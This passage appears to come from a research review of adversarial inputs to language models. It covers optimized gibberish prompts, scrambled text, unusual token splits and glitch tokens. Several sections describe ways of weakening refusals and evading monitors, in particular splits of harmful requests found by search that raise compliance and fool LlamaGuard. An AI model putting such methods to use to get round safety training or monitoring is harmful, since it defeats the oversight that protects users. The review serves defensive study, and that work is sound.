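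Natural prompts gave similar results in the same tests. On average, 61 percent of their tokens could be removed without changing the continuation, and the remaining tokens often formed a telegraphic list of words. Gibberish prompts thus seem to work partly because models also rely on a few keywords and the final token when processing ordinary text. The comparison is imperfect because the natural prompts were longer, averaging 39 tokens, and so had more tokens that could be removed.

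### Reliance on rare tokens

The gibberish prompts differ more clearly from natural ones in their choice of tokens. Melamed, McCabe and Huang had the training data for two of their models, the story model and Pythia-1.4B. For both models, the gibberish prompts contained more tokens that are rare in that data than the natural prompts did.

They also measured how evenly the prompts spread their choices over the tokens they use. If q(t) is the share of all tokens that are t, and N is the number of different tokens, then

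normalized entropy = −Σ q(t) log q(t) / log N

A value of 1 means every token is equally common. Natural language scores lower because a few words, such as "the", occur very often. The story model's natural prompts scored 0.71 and their twins scored 0.90. For Pythia-1.4B, the scores were 0.80 and 0.93.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang suggest that rare tokens, which the model has had less training on, may give the search a stronger signal, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that rare tokens turn up by chance, because most tokens in any vocabulary are rare and a search that ignores readability doesn't favor common ones. Comparing the twins with random draws from the vocabulary would show whether they contain more rare tokens than chance would produce.

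### Telling the two kinds of prompt apart from activations

Although the two prompts in a pair have similar effects, the model represents them differently. Melamed, McCabe and Huang took the activations at the last token of each prompt and ranked the individual numbers, or features, by how much their averages differed between natural and gibberish prompts. They then trained sparse probes, which use only the highest-ranked features. These probes distinguished the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy, often using just a few features.

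The researchers ran two baselines to check that a probe would not find a difference between just any two sets of prompts. The probe had to separate natural prompts from other natural prompts in the first baseline and from random prompts in the second. Its accuracy was close to chance in both.

The first baseline is reassuring. The second is puzzling because random tokens are about as improbable as optimized ones, so a probe should easily separate them from natural text. If it really can't, the probes must be detecting something specific to optimized prompts, not just strangeness. But the paper gives little detail about how the random prompts were made, so the evidence for this is weak.

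Some of the probes' accuracy may also come from the last token itself. Twins on the open models sometimes end in odd clusters of punctuation, such as "?).", where the natural prompt ends in a period. Activations at that position reflect both the last token and everything before it. Comparing pairs with the same final token would separate the token's effect from that of the preceding text.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang expected the distinguishing features to be especially important to the gibberish prompts. To test this, they set the features to zero, one layer at a time, and checked how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. Zeroing these features changed the predictions more than zeroing random ones, but in most layers it affected natural and gibberish prompts about equally. *Intriguing properties of language models*, George Washington University's summary of the group's work,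 describes this result as "no causally distinct subspace", meaning that no separate set of features alone makes gibberish work.

A feature can evidently differ between two kinds of prompt and still serve the same function in both. But the test is limited because features with large values tend to show large differences, and setting them to zero could disrupt the network on any prompt. The ten most likely next tokens are also a coarse measure and could miss changes later in the reply.

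### From the first layer to the last

The same researchers also examined where in the model the two prompts in a pair come to have the same effect. A model normally converts only its final layer's activations into next-token probabilities. The researchers applied that conversion to every layer and, at each one, computed the KL divergence between the probabilities for the natural prompt and those for its twin.

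In the instruction-tuned models, the predictions for the two prompts were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. In the base models, which have had no instruction tuning, the predictions tended to differ more from the start but to converge similarly near the end.

Some convergence was inevitable, because the researchers had selected twins that produced similar replies. Its timing is more informative. The predictions differed most in the middle of the network, whereas we would expect them to converge early and stay together if the model first translated the gibberish into something like the natural prompt and then answered that. The early similarity may mean less, because the method for converting internal states into predictions is designed for the final layer and may reveal little about the first few.

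### Whether gibberish has its own pathway

In an earlier study, *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) argued for a stronger conclusion, that models process machine-made prompts along a distinct pathway. They tested two of Meta's OPT models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on more than 20 factual tasks, such as naming the continent a place belongs to. They compared prompts written by people with two machine-made kinds, one made of real tokens and the other of learned vectors.

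Of the internal units active for either of two prompts on the same task, 33 to 66 percent were active for both when the prompts were of the same kind, but only 13 to 26 percent when they were of different kinds. Linear classifiers could also identify the kind of prompt from any layer, even on tasks not in their training data.

The words that most strongly activated the units typical of human prompts were mainly well-formed, while the units typical of machine-made prompts responded more to code, symbols and word fragments. For the prompts made of real tokens, this analysis is based on only four units in each model.

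Both studies could identify the kind of prompt a model had received from its activations. They disagree on whether gibberish works through separate mechanisms, which the later study tests better. The earlier one, by Kervadec and colleagues, measured which units were active but did not switch any off. Also, on the larger model, its human prompts gave the right answer 29 percent of the time and its machine-made prompts of real tokens 46 percent, so some of the difference in activations may reflect different answers, a problem that evil twins largely avoid.

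The results are still compatible. In 2023, Kervadec and two colleagues looked at units inside each layer, while Melamed, McCabe and Huang deleted features from each layer's output. Different units could feed into the same output features, so gibberish might take a partly different route to a shared representation. Kervadec and the same two colleagues also worked on *Evil twins are not that evil*, which explains gibberish prompts mostly by how models process language in general.

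### Using activations for detection

A monitor that reads only replies is unlikely to detect an evil twin, because the reply looks like an answer to an ordinary prompt. The model's activations still carry a signal, and Melamed, McCabe and Huang suggest that a provider could train a simple classifier on them to flag optimized prompts before the model has finished processing the input.

Such a classifier would detect a prompt's form, not its purpose, so it would flag the gibberish about aerating soil and miss a harmful request in plain English. It would also need a very low rate of false alarms. If one prompt in 100,000 is optimized and the classifier is right 99 percent of the time on both optimized and ordinary prompts, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every optimized prompt it caught. Code, typing errors and uncommon languages could all cause false alarms, and the study does not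 report separate results for them.

Other researchers have used activations to stop attacks directly. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a defense that bypasses layers whose activations are associated with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training. The defense stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts, including cases where it only disrupted the reply, and left the replies to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. The evaluation did not assess gibberish prompts separately.

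It is uncertain whether the signal is as clear in larger models. The probes for evil twins were tested on models of at most 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Kervadec and colleagues found somewhat more overlap between human and machine-made prompts in the larger of their two models. This could mean that the difference shrinks with scale, but two small models aren't enough to establish a trend.

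Melamed, McCabe and Huang also did not test their probes on prompts made to avoid them. All their twins came from versions of one search method, which was not designed to evade probes. Google DeepMind's experience suggests that this omission matters. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, a different task from spotting gibberish. Their work led to probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but they report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

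## Scrambled text that models can still read

An evil twin only has to produce the same replies as a natural prompt. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead looked for strings that look like noise but preserve the content of a sentence, so that a model can answer new questions about it. They argue that such strings contain "latent features" that models can use, and are not just a glitch. Their experiments show that models can extract a lot of information from badly damaged text. The claim about features is harder to support, because much of the original wording survives in the strings.

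### Searching for a string that translates back

The search is a variant of GCG whose target is the original sentence. For a sentence S, it looks for the string x that maximizes

Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(S | x, t)

where M ranges over several models and t over several requests to reconstruct the sentence, such as an instruction to translate the string into natural language. P_M(S | x, t) is the probability that model M replies with exactly S.

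The search starts with the sentence's own words, shuffled, with exclamation marks inserted at random. It then swaps one token at a time, as GCG does, but uses every model's gradients to choose candidates. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the program converts each candidate back into plain text before scoring it on all of them. Duan and colleagues used two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, so that the strings would depend less on the quirks of either one.

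One of their sentences was "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative". The scrambled version begins:

> EcoGardenslaz proceeded thus,- sust "able deix um nouvelles packstoff launchedierteutabetLng initiative.

A patient reader can recover most of this. The company's name, "launched" and "initiative" all appear, some with extra letters attached. "Sustainable" is missing its middle letters, "nouvelles" is French for "new", and "Packstoff" is German for packaging material. The rest is a jumble that includes the words "sentence", "grammar" and "Parse". These words may hint that the text needs decoding, and the search would favor such hints, but Duan and colleagues did not test this.

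The search optimized for accurate translation back into English, but the output matched the original exactly for only 56 percent of the factual sentences and 66 percent of the arithmetic problems.

### Answering questions about scrambled text

The main tests scrambled the background information and left the question in plain English. For the first test, GPT-3.5 wrote short statements about fictional companies and people, so that models could not answer from memory. The researchers kept 100 of these, most with two questions each. The second test used 100 short, easy problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

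The baseline was the search's starting point, the original words in shuffled order with added symbols. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Facts: natural | Facts: shuffled | Facts: scrambled by search | Arithmetic: natural | Arithmetic: shuffled | Arithmetic: scrambled by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two search models | 93% | 48% | 90% | 74% | 16% | 31% |
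| Average of five other models | 98% | 54% | 80% | 88% | 27% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 75% |

The five models not used in the search, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, kept about 82 percent of their normal accuracy on facts and 62 percent on arithmetic.

The strings found by search did much better than the shuffled ones, even though the shuffled ones contain every original word, so keywords can't be the whole explanation. The search may have put the words in a more useful order, since most of the words in the EcoGardens example follow the order of the original sentence. It may also have added helpful cues such as "Parse". The advantage depends somewhat on the format. On arithmetic, the average gain over shuffled text fell from 27 points to 18 when the scrambled problem came in an earlier message than the question.

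Models other than the two used in the search also seem able to read the strings. Vicuna, one of the search models, solved only 20 percent of the scrambled arithmetic problems, while Llama-3-70B, which was not used in the search, solved 75 percent. General skill at reading and reasoning apparently matters more than having been used in the search. Models can also read the strings without alignment training. Given eight worked examples in plain English, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B solved 38 and 42 percent of the scrambled problems, compared with 71 and 87 percent of the natural ones.

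The factual questions are a fairly weak test of comprehension. One asks which company launched a new sustainable packing initiative. This question repeats almost the whole statement, so the model only has to find a company name in the string.

Arithmetic is more demanding because a model has to match each number to the right object. In one problem, Carly collects seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with 14 arms, and the model has to count the arms. The scrambled version contains all three numbers, but 7 comes shortly before "seastar" and 14 just before "starfish", so matching each number to the nearest animal would give the wrong answer. Knowing that starfish usually have five arms would help.

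Duan and colleagues also tested whether a list of keywords would work as well as the scrambled text. They kept the most influential 70 percent of the tokens in each arithmetic problem, in their original order, and deleted the rest. Four models scored between 12 and 25 percent on these lists, compared with 41 to 75 percent on the scrambled versions. But the published example of a keyword list omits the number 14, which makes the problem unsolvable. A fairer comparison would delete from the scrambled string only the tokens that did not come from the original problem.

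Models can also read some damaged text that no search has optimized. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) randomly reordered the letters of every word in recent news sentences, so that "Jon Rahm won" became "oJn amRh wno". GPT-4's reconstructions removed 95 percent of the damage, measured by the number of single-character edits needed to restore the original. In a question-answering test, GPT-4 was more accurate with readable evidence than with evidence whose letters had been replaced at random, and it kept about 88 percent of that gain when the evidence was scrambled. The other models they tested did much worse when every letter could move. This shows that some of the ability Duan and colleagues observed existed in 2023 without optimization of the text.

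### Training on scrambled instructions

Duan and colleagues next tested whether models could learn to follow instructions from scrambled examples. They used LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen instructions and answers. Many instructions were too long for the search, so GPT-4 shortened them first. The researchers then scrambled the instructions, left the answers in plain English and fine-tuned three models on the result. GPT-4o compared each model's replies with those of a copy trained on the short, unscrambled instructions.

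The models trained on scrambled instructions won 49.78 percent of these comparisons for Llama-3-8B, 47.13 percent for Gemma-2-9B and 52.22 percent for Llama-3-70B. The average is 49.71 percent, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. (One passage in the paper gives the average as 48.82 percent.)

Two control groups help show how much the instructions contributed. One received random tokens in place of each instruction, and the other received nothing. The table gives overall scores out of 100 on MixEval, a benchmark that combines questions from many existing tests.

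| Model | Natural instructions | Scrambled | Empty | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.7 | 54.7 | 51.6 | 49.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.5 | 60.5 | 58.2 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.0 | 74.8 | 63.1 | 62.7 |

Leaving out the instructions lowered the scores of the two smaller models by only 4.1 and 2.3 points. Scrambled instructions therefore had little room to do worse than natural ones, so the near-tie between them is not very informative. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B scored higher after training with empty instructions than with natural ones (57.9 against 54.5). Llama-3-70B provides better evidence, since it lost 12.9 points without instructions but only 1.2 with scrambled ones. This suggests that it used the content of the scrambled instructions.

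The empty-instruction control comes from *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), in which Hewitt, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on only the answers from LIMA. These models won about 43 percent of comparisons against copies trained on both instructions and answers. The base models, without either kind of training, won 2.4 and 4.7 percent.

Pretraining seems to explain much of this. In 80 percent of cases, Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to the right answer to an instruction than to the answer to a different instruction, even before any fine-tuning. The rate was about the same after fine-tuning. The pretrained model mostly lacked a tendency to write answers of that kind at all, which it can learn from training on answers alone. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses the same design to isolate the instruction-processing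 ability that models acquire in pretraining. A win rate near 50 percent is less surprising given that most of the improvement doesn't require a readable instruction.

The experiment also lacks a control that trains on shuffled instructions, even though Duan and colleagues used shuffled text as their baseline for answering questions. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, ran a similar test without any search. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 examples, once with normal instructions and once with the words of each instruction in random order. The model trained on shuffled instructions scored 62.3 percent on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and 58.0 percent on GSM8K, compared with 60.9 and 56.0 percent for the model trained on normal ones. Both differences are about as large as the reported uncertainty, so shuffling probably made no difference. Some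 examples included a separate, unshuffled input text, from which the model could often infer the task. Still, if shuffling does no harm, an equally good result with searched strings is weak evidence that the search adds anything.

In another experiment, more specific to their strings, Duan and colleagues scrambled 1,333 training problems and 654 test problems from GSM8K, then trained four models on different versions of the training set. On the scrambled test problems, average accuracy was 31.8 percent after training on scrambled problems, 20.6 percent after training on natural ones, 14.5 percent with empty instructions, and 11.9 percent with random ones. The search evidently leaves regularities that models can learn to decode. It is uncertain whether those regularities go beyond shuffled words and stray symbols, because this experiment also has no shuffled training set. Duan and colleagues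 acknowledge that, in general, training on scrambled GSM8K problems did not match training on natural ones.

### How the models recover the meaning

Duan and colleagues propose that a model ignores the noise tokens and infers how the remaining words fit together, with help from the question. To test the first part, they removed one token at a time from the scrambled arithmetic problems and measured how far this moved Llama-3-8B's final-layer activations at the last position:

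I(x_i) = ‖h(x) − h(x without x_i)‖

Here h is the vector of activations that the model uses to predict the next token, and the bars denote the length of the difference. Tokens that also appear in the original problem tended to have higher scores, which supports the idea that the model relies more on the surviving words. However, many small effects can add up, so low scores for individual noise tokens do not show that the model ignores the noise as a whole. Deleting all the noise at once and checking the answers would test this more directly.

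Duan and colleagues compared the model's representations of the scrambled and natural versions as they added more of the question. The representations became more similar, especially when the added words related to the content. The researchers conclude that the question helps the model organize the keywords.

That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In models of this type, later tokens can't change the activations at earlier positions, so the measurement must include positions in the question. Both versions end with the same question, which would make their activations more similar even if the model had understood nothing. Adding the same question to an unrelated statement would show how much of the convergence comes from the shared text.

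The researchers also converted activations in the middle layers into tokens. In one case the surviving keywords were "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives", and the decoded sequence included "receives a salary", which is closer to normal English. A probe trained to identify grammatical relations in ordinary sentences found a roughly sensible structure in the EcoGardens string. These are individual examples, and the researchers chose which part of the EcoGardens structure to highlight, so the results illustrate the proposed mechanism but don't show how often it operates.

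Research on scrambled letters suggests a somewhat different balance between words and context. According to *Word Form Matters* (2025), models recover a scrambled word's meaning gradually across their layers and rely mainly on its form, while humans shift between form and context depending on how badly the word is scrambled. This finding and the earlier one could both be right, because recognizing a damaged word and working out its relation to other words are different tasks.

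### Whether the strings are features or bugs

The phrase "not bugs but features" comes from research on images. Small changes to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, can make a neural network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these changes often exploit real patterns in the data that help predict the right label but are fragile and meaningless to humans. In their key experiment, they altered images to make a network misclassify them, labeled each image with the resulting wrong class, and trained a new network on them. Every label looked wrong to a person, but the new network still classified normal images better than chance, so the alterations must have contained useful information about the classes.

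Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the search method affects whether alterations that fool one network also fool others. Nakkiran searched for alterations that fooled one network but not a group of others. Under one limit on the size of the changes, these fooled a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for the standard method, and training on them no longer taught a network to classify normal images. In reply, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that some adversarial examples are bugs, and said they had meant only that features are partly responsible. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also distinguishes between adversarial examples that are bugs and those that arise from features.

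Duan and colleagues' search rewards strings that more than one model can translate, so we should expect it to find patterns that models share. Their results still rule out the idea that all strange-looking strings are glitches of a single model. But people can recognize much of the useful information in the scrambled sentences, unlike in the image experiment, where it was hidden from them. NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025), an article from the university where several of the researchers work, describes the strings as having "no recognizable words", although its own examples include "stock", "last", "starfish" and "arms".

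Duan and colleagues acknowledge that tokens from the original sentence inevitably remain in the strings. When they started without these tokens and barred the search from using them, performance was much worse, though they give no figures. That version is the closest to the image experiment, and its poor results suggest that models rely mostly on the surviving words to understand the strings. A test with human readers would also help, since nobody has measured how many of the questions a person could answer from the same strings.

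Even gibberish found without the original words can be partly intelligible to people. Rakotonirina and colleagues marked which tokens in their optimized prompts seemed important to the continuation. The marked tokens had a median of two substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, compared with 15 for the others. However, they could see the continuation when they marked the tokens, so the result doesn't mean they could have predicted it.

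The question-answering tests used only harmless scrambled sentences, so they do not show whether a model would refuse a harmful request scrambled in the same way. A filter could still look for the keywords that survive the scrambling.

Scrambled sentences also differ from the gibberish that Cherepanova and Zou used to elicit chosen replies. Surviving words explain much of how a model can answer a question about EcoGardens, but they can't explain why a model writes the chosen reply when the gibberish contains almost none of that reply's words. The gibberish also may not carry a message, since Cherepanova and Zou's search only had to make one fixed reply likely. A scrambled sentence has to contain enough information to answer questions that weren't used in the search that produced it.

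## Unusual token splits and rarely trained tokens

Unlike scrambling a sentence, splitting it into unusual tokens changes only the vectors that the model receives, not the text that a person sees. Models usually still understand the text, but they may become less likely to refuse a harmful request. Some tokens cause trouble even in a standard split because they almost never appeared in the model's training data. Models often can't even repeat these "glitch tokens".

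### How many ways a word can split

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, or BPE. The algorithm starts with a vocabulary of single characters or bytes. It finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so a given text always gets the same split, called the canonical split. The shorter tokens stay in the vocabulary, so the same text can also be split in other ways.

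*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how many ways a word can be split, using "revolution" and a toy vocabulary of single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The canonical split is the whole word. Every other split keeps "v" as its own token and involves three choices: "re" or two letters, "ol" or two letters, and "ution" or five letters. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 splits, or nine with the whole word. Adding "vol" to the vocabulary would raise the total to 13, because the letters "vol" could then be tokenised in three ways instead of two.

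For longer text, a simple recurrence gives the count:

N(j) = Σ N(i), with N(0) = 1

N(j) is the number of ways to split the first j characters into tokens, and the sum covers every earlier position i where the characters between i and j form a single token. The total grows exponentially with the length of the text. If each word in a 20-word sentence had nine splits, the sentence would have about 10^19 splits, of which training normally uses one.

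### How well models read other splits

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model the same questions in the canonical split, in a random finer split and as single characters. The table shows what share of its normal score each model kept on average.

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
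| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that did better on normal input also lost less performance, and finer splits generally caused larger losses. All three models replied in canonical tokens however the question was split.

These averages overstate the weaker results because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, OLMo's accuracy fell from 85.4 to 36.4 percent when the text was split into single characters. It kept 43 percent of its original score, but guessing among four answers would give about 25 percent accuracy, so OLMo kept only 19 percent of its advantage over guessing. Qwen's accuracy on the same questions fell by only 3.6 points.

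Unusual splits also do less harm in English than in many other languages. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested 27 languages and found that random splits lowered average scores by 24 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11 percent for Qwen3-8B and 10 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Scores fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Most of the loss remained even when the unusual split had almost exactly as many tokens as the canonical one, so longer inputs can't be the main cause. The loss was somewhat smaller for larger models. On a set of math problems, it was 21 percent for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 16 percent for the 14-billion-parameter version.

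Models sometimes perform better with an unusual split than with the one they were trained on. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, as "1", "000" and "000", so that each group corresponded to millions, thousands or units. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. Splitting the text into single characters raised its accuracy at identifying what a piece of code does from 68.6 to 82.9 percent, and at counting letters from 66.5 to 73.5 percent.

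Zheng and colleagues also investigated how models acquire this ability. Base models gave garbled replies to questions split into single characters. One began its reply to a recipe request with "I aam glade tio hear". But the base version of Llama-3.1-8B repeated unusually split words correctly 91 percent of the time, almost as often as the instruction-tuned version. Neither version did much better than chance at telling an unusually split word from a real misspelling.

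The researchers conclude that both the base model and the instruction-tuned model recognize the words but treat them as misspelled. The base model continues in the same style, while the instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the question looks. In support, they found that the benefit of instruction tuning nearly disappeared when they removed the markers that separate the user's message from the reply.

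### Splits that weaken refusals

In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) examined whether safety training also carries over to other splits, using small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. On 15 harmless multiple-choice questions, accuracy declined gradually as the splits moved further from the canonical one, which suggests that the models lose the meaning little by little.

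They then used automated search to find splits of harmful requests that made the models more likely to comply. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores for AdvBench requests, with GCG suffixes included for comparison. StrongREJECT scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher for accurate, relevant help.

| Model | Canonical split | GCG suffix | Split found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.275 |
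| Gemma 2 | 0.020 | 0.170 | 0.150 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 | 0.044 | 0.214 |

The scores are still fairly low, so most replies were probably refusals or of little use. But the scores are 7 to 14 times as high as with the canonical split, even though the text of the requests was the same. For Llama 3 and OLMo 2, the unusual splits also worked much better than the suffixes.

Geh and colleagues attribute this to the difference in size between pretraining and alignment training. Pretraining uses so much text that the meaning of a word spreads to many of its possible splits, even though training includes only canonical ones. Alignment training is much smaller, so it may attach refusals mainly to the canonical split. The model could then understand a request with unusual splits but fail to refuse it.

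The first part of this explanation is plausible. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" as one token but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries". The two words share no tokens, so a model has to learn something about how tokens are spelled to connect them. Earlier research cited by Zheng and colleagues suggests that models learn spelling in general because they need to make connections like this.

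There is less evidence for the second part. The search selected splits for compliance, so an extensive search might find some that elicit it even if refusals carried over fairly well. Geh and colleagues also tried random splits, which avoid this problem. Compliance tended to rise with distance from the canonical split, though for Llama 3 it then fell. We would expect that pattern if refusals fade before understanding does. However, this experiment used only one request, for malware to attack a bank.

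Zheng and colleagues' results also complicate the explanation. Models learn to answer unusually split questions fluently during instruction tuning, which is small compared with pretraining and uses only canonical splits, so a small amount of training can affect a model's behavior on splits that training did not include. Refusal may generalize less well because it depends on recognizing that a request is harmful, while fluency does not depend on the content. Alternatively, the model may treat the request as badly misspelled, and misspellings may weaken refusals in general. Comparing the unusual splits with real typing errors in the same requests would help separate these explanations.

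The most direct test of the argument would be to repeat the safety training with varied splits and see whether refusals improve. Steger and colleagues did something similar with word games, such as counting the letters in a word. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on canonical splits, and it reached 94 percent accuracy. When they searched for the worst split of each question, accuracy fell to 6.1 percent. After fine-tuning on varied splits, it fell only to 69.6 percent, and accuracy on canonical splits was about the same as before.

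This shows that a model can depend heavily on the exact splits in its fine-tuning data. Refusals may be less sensitive to the splits, because the letters inside a token matter less in most requests than in word games. Geh and colleagues suggest that a full solution might require including safety in pretraining. When Steger and colleagues tested a very small model, varying the splits in pretraining alone gave only mild protection, while also varying them in fine-tuning helped substantially. Adding varied splits to alignment training may take less compute than changing pretraining, but nobody in these studies tried it with refusals.

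### What a monitor sees, and when retokenizing helps

Because the text is unchanged, a person reading a log of the conversation would see an ordinary harmful request and no sign of why the model complied, and a filter for strange text would not flag the request.

A guard model that classifies text by its meaning is less vulnerable, as long as it tokenizes the text itself. Geh and colleagues gave the unusual splits directly to LlamaGuard, which shares Llama 3's tokenizer. The share of AdvBench requests that it wrongly labeled safe rose from 3 to 16 percent, even though the search had targeted only the chat model. If LlamaGuard had received only the text, it would have processed the canonical split and should have missed about 3 percent.

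A provider can protect the main model in the same way, by converting incoming tokens back to text and tokenizing that text again, which removes the unusual split. A service that accepts only text doesn't need this step, because its users don't control the tokenization.

Retokenizing doesn't protect open-weight models, since anyone who runs one can skip it. It also causes a problem for services that accept tokens directly, because different tokens can stand for the same text, and the provider can't tell from the text which one the user supplied. Geh and colleagues counted 8,381 pairs of such tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary and 309,862 in Llama 3's. This affects users who need particular tokens, but it isn't a way around the defense, because the new split should still be canonical.

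Unusual splits can also arise without an attacker. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that developers sometimes change a tokenizer after pretraining, for example to remove redundant tokens or improve support for a language. The model may then receive the same text in a split that never appeared in pretraining. Retokenizing with the new tokenizer would not help in that case. Retokenizing also doesn't help with glitch tokens, because they belong to the canonical split.

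### Where glitch tokens come from

Developers usually build the tokenizer from a separate, smaller dataset than the one they train the model on. A string that is common in the tokenizer's data can therefore get its own token but hardly appear in the model's data. BPE also leaves rarely used fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome", which BPE created as a step toward the token for the username "TheNitromeFan". The tokenizer almost always uses the longer token, so the fragment rarely appears on its own.

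In many models, a token's input embedding receives a learning signal only when the token appears in the training text. If the token never appears, its embedding stays near its random starting value or shrinks toward zero, depending on the training method. When the token then appears in an input, the model receives a vector with almost no information about the string.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) provides evidence that training the tokenizer and the model on different data is an important cause of under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed only ten such tokens in GPT-NeoX-20B, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset. They confirmed 178 in OLMo 7B, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data.

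The phenomenon became widely known in February 2023, when Rumbelow and Watkins reported a set of anomalous tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3, including the best-known example, "SolidGoldMagikarp", in their post *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*. Many of the tokens made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, a setting that should remove randomness. A reader of the post suggested a common source for several of the strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan".

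### The study of 7,895 glitch tokens

The first large study was *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024). They tested the 182,517 tokens in the vocabularies of three tokenizers on seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model had to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters. They classed 7,895 tokens as glitch tokens because the model failed at least one of these tasks.

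The failures took five forms: misspelling the token, declining to answer, producing something unrelated, repeating the question and writing random characters. Random characters made up 72 percent of GPT-4's failures on the repetition task. In another example, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 correctly answered a question about the game studio Nitrome when the question had a space after "The". Without the space, "TheNitrome" became a single token, and the model wrote about curry dishes.

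The total of 7,895 glitch tokens includes some that were not rare in training. It includes "wurden", a very common German word, because Llama-2-13B changed it to "werden" when asked to repeat it. Glitch tokens made up more than 2 percent of all tokens in three widely used fine-tuning datasets, so many of them must be fairly common. The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 shared only about a third of their glitch tokens, even though they use the same vocabulary. If missing training data were the main cause, we would expect much more overlap.

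Stricter tests find far fewer of these tokens. Land and Bartolo counted a token as under-trained only if the model gave it a probability below 1 percent in prompts designed to make the model repeat it, and they confirmed 20 in Llama-2-7B. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) counted every token that the chat version of the same model failed to repeat exactly, and found 6,425, a fifth of the vocabulary. Across the models Land and Bartolo examined, under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary.

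### Finding glitch tokens without testing them all

Prompting a model with every entry in its vocabulary is slow, so researchers look for signs of poor training first. In models with separate input and output embeddings, Land and Bartolo used the length of the input embedding, which is unusually small for tokens that rarely appeared. Other models use one table for both purposes. For those, they averaged the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, and measured each token's distance from that average:

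distance(t) = 1 − (e_t · u) / (‖e_t‖ ‖u‖)

Here e_t is the embedding of token t, and u is the average embedding of unused tokens. The distance between them is zero when they point in the same direction. This distance helps identify rarely trained tokens because training lowers the score of every token except the correct next one. Tokens that are never correct receive similar adjustments at every step, so their embeddings end up pointing in similar directions.

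OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare these measures with token counts from that data, and they found a strong correlation. They found 175 under-trained tokens when they tested only the most suspicious 2 percent, compared with 191 when they tested almost the whole vocabulary.

Li and colleagues' detector also uses embeddings. It relies on their finding that glitch tokens tend to cluster, and it detected 63 percent of them on average. Zhang and colleagues instead looked inside the network and found that glitch tokens produce unusual patterns in the attention weights, which control how information moves between positions, and in the layers that process each position separately. In Llama 2, the differences were greatest in the later layers. A classifier trained on a small sample of these activations reached an average F1 score of 0.86, where 1 means no missed tokens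 and no false alarms.

A more recent method, *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), makes fewer assumptions about what a glitch token looks like inside the model. It searches for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about its next prediction. The paper reports better accuracy than earlier methods on ten models.

### Repairing glitch tokens with a different split

Zhang and colleagues fixed about 50 percent of glitch tokens, on average across five models, by pushing their activations back toward the normal range. Their method has to intervene while the model is running, and other methods edit the model's weights. Many providers avoid such changes because they would have to retest the whole system.

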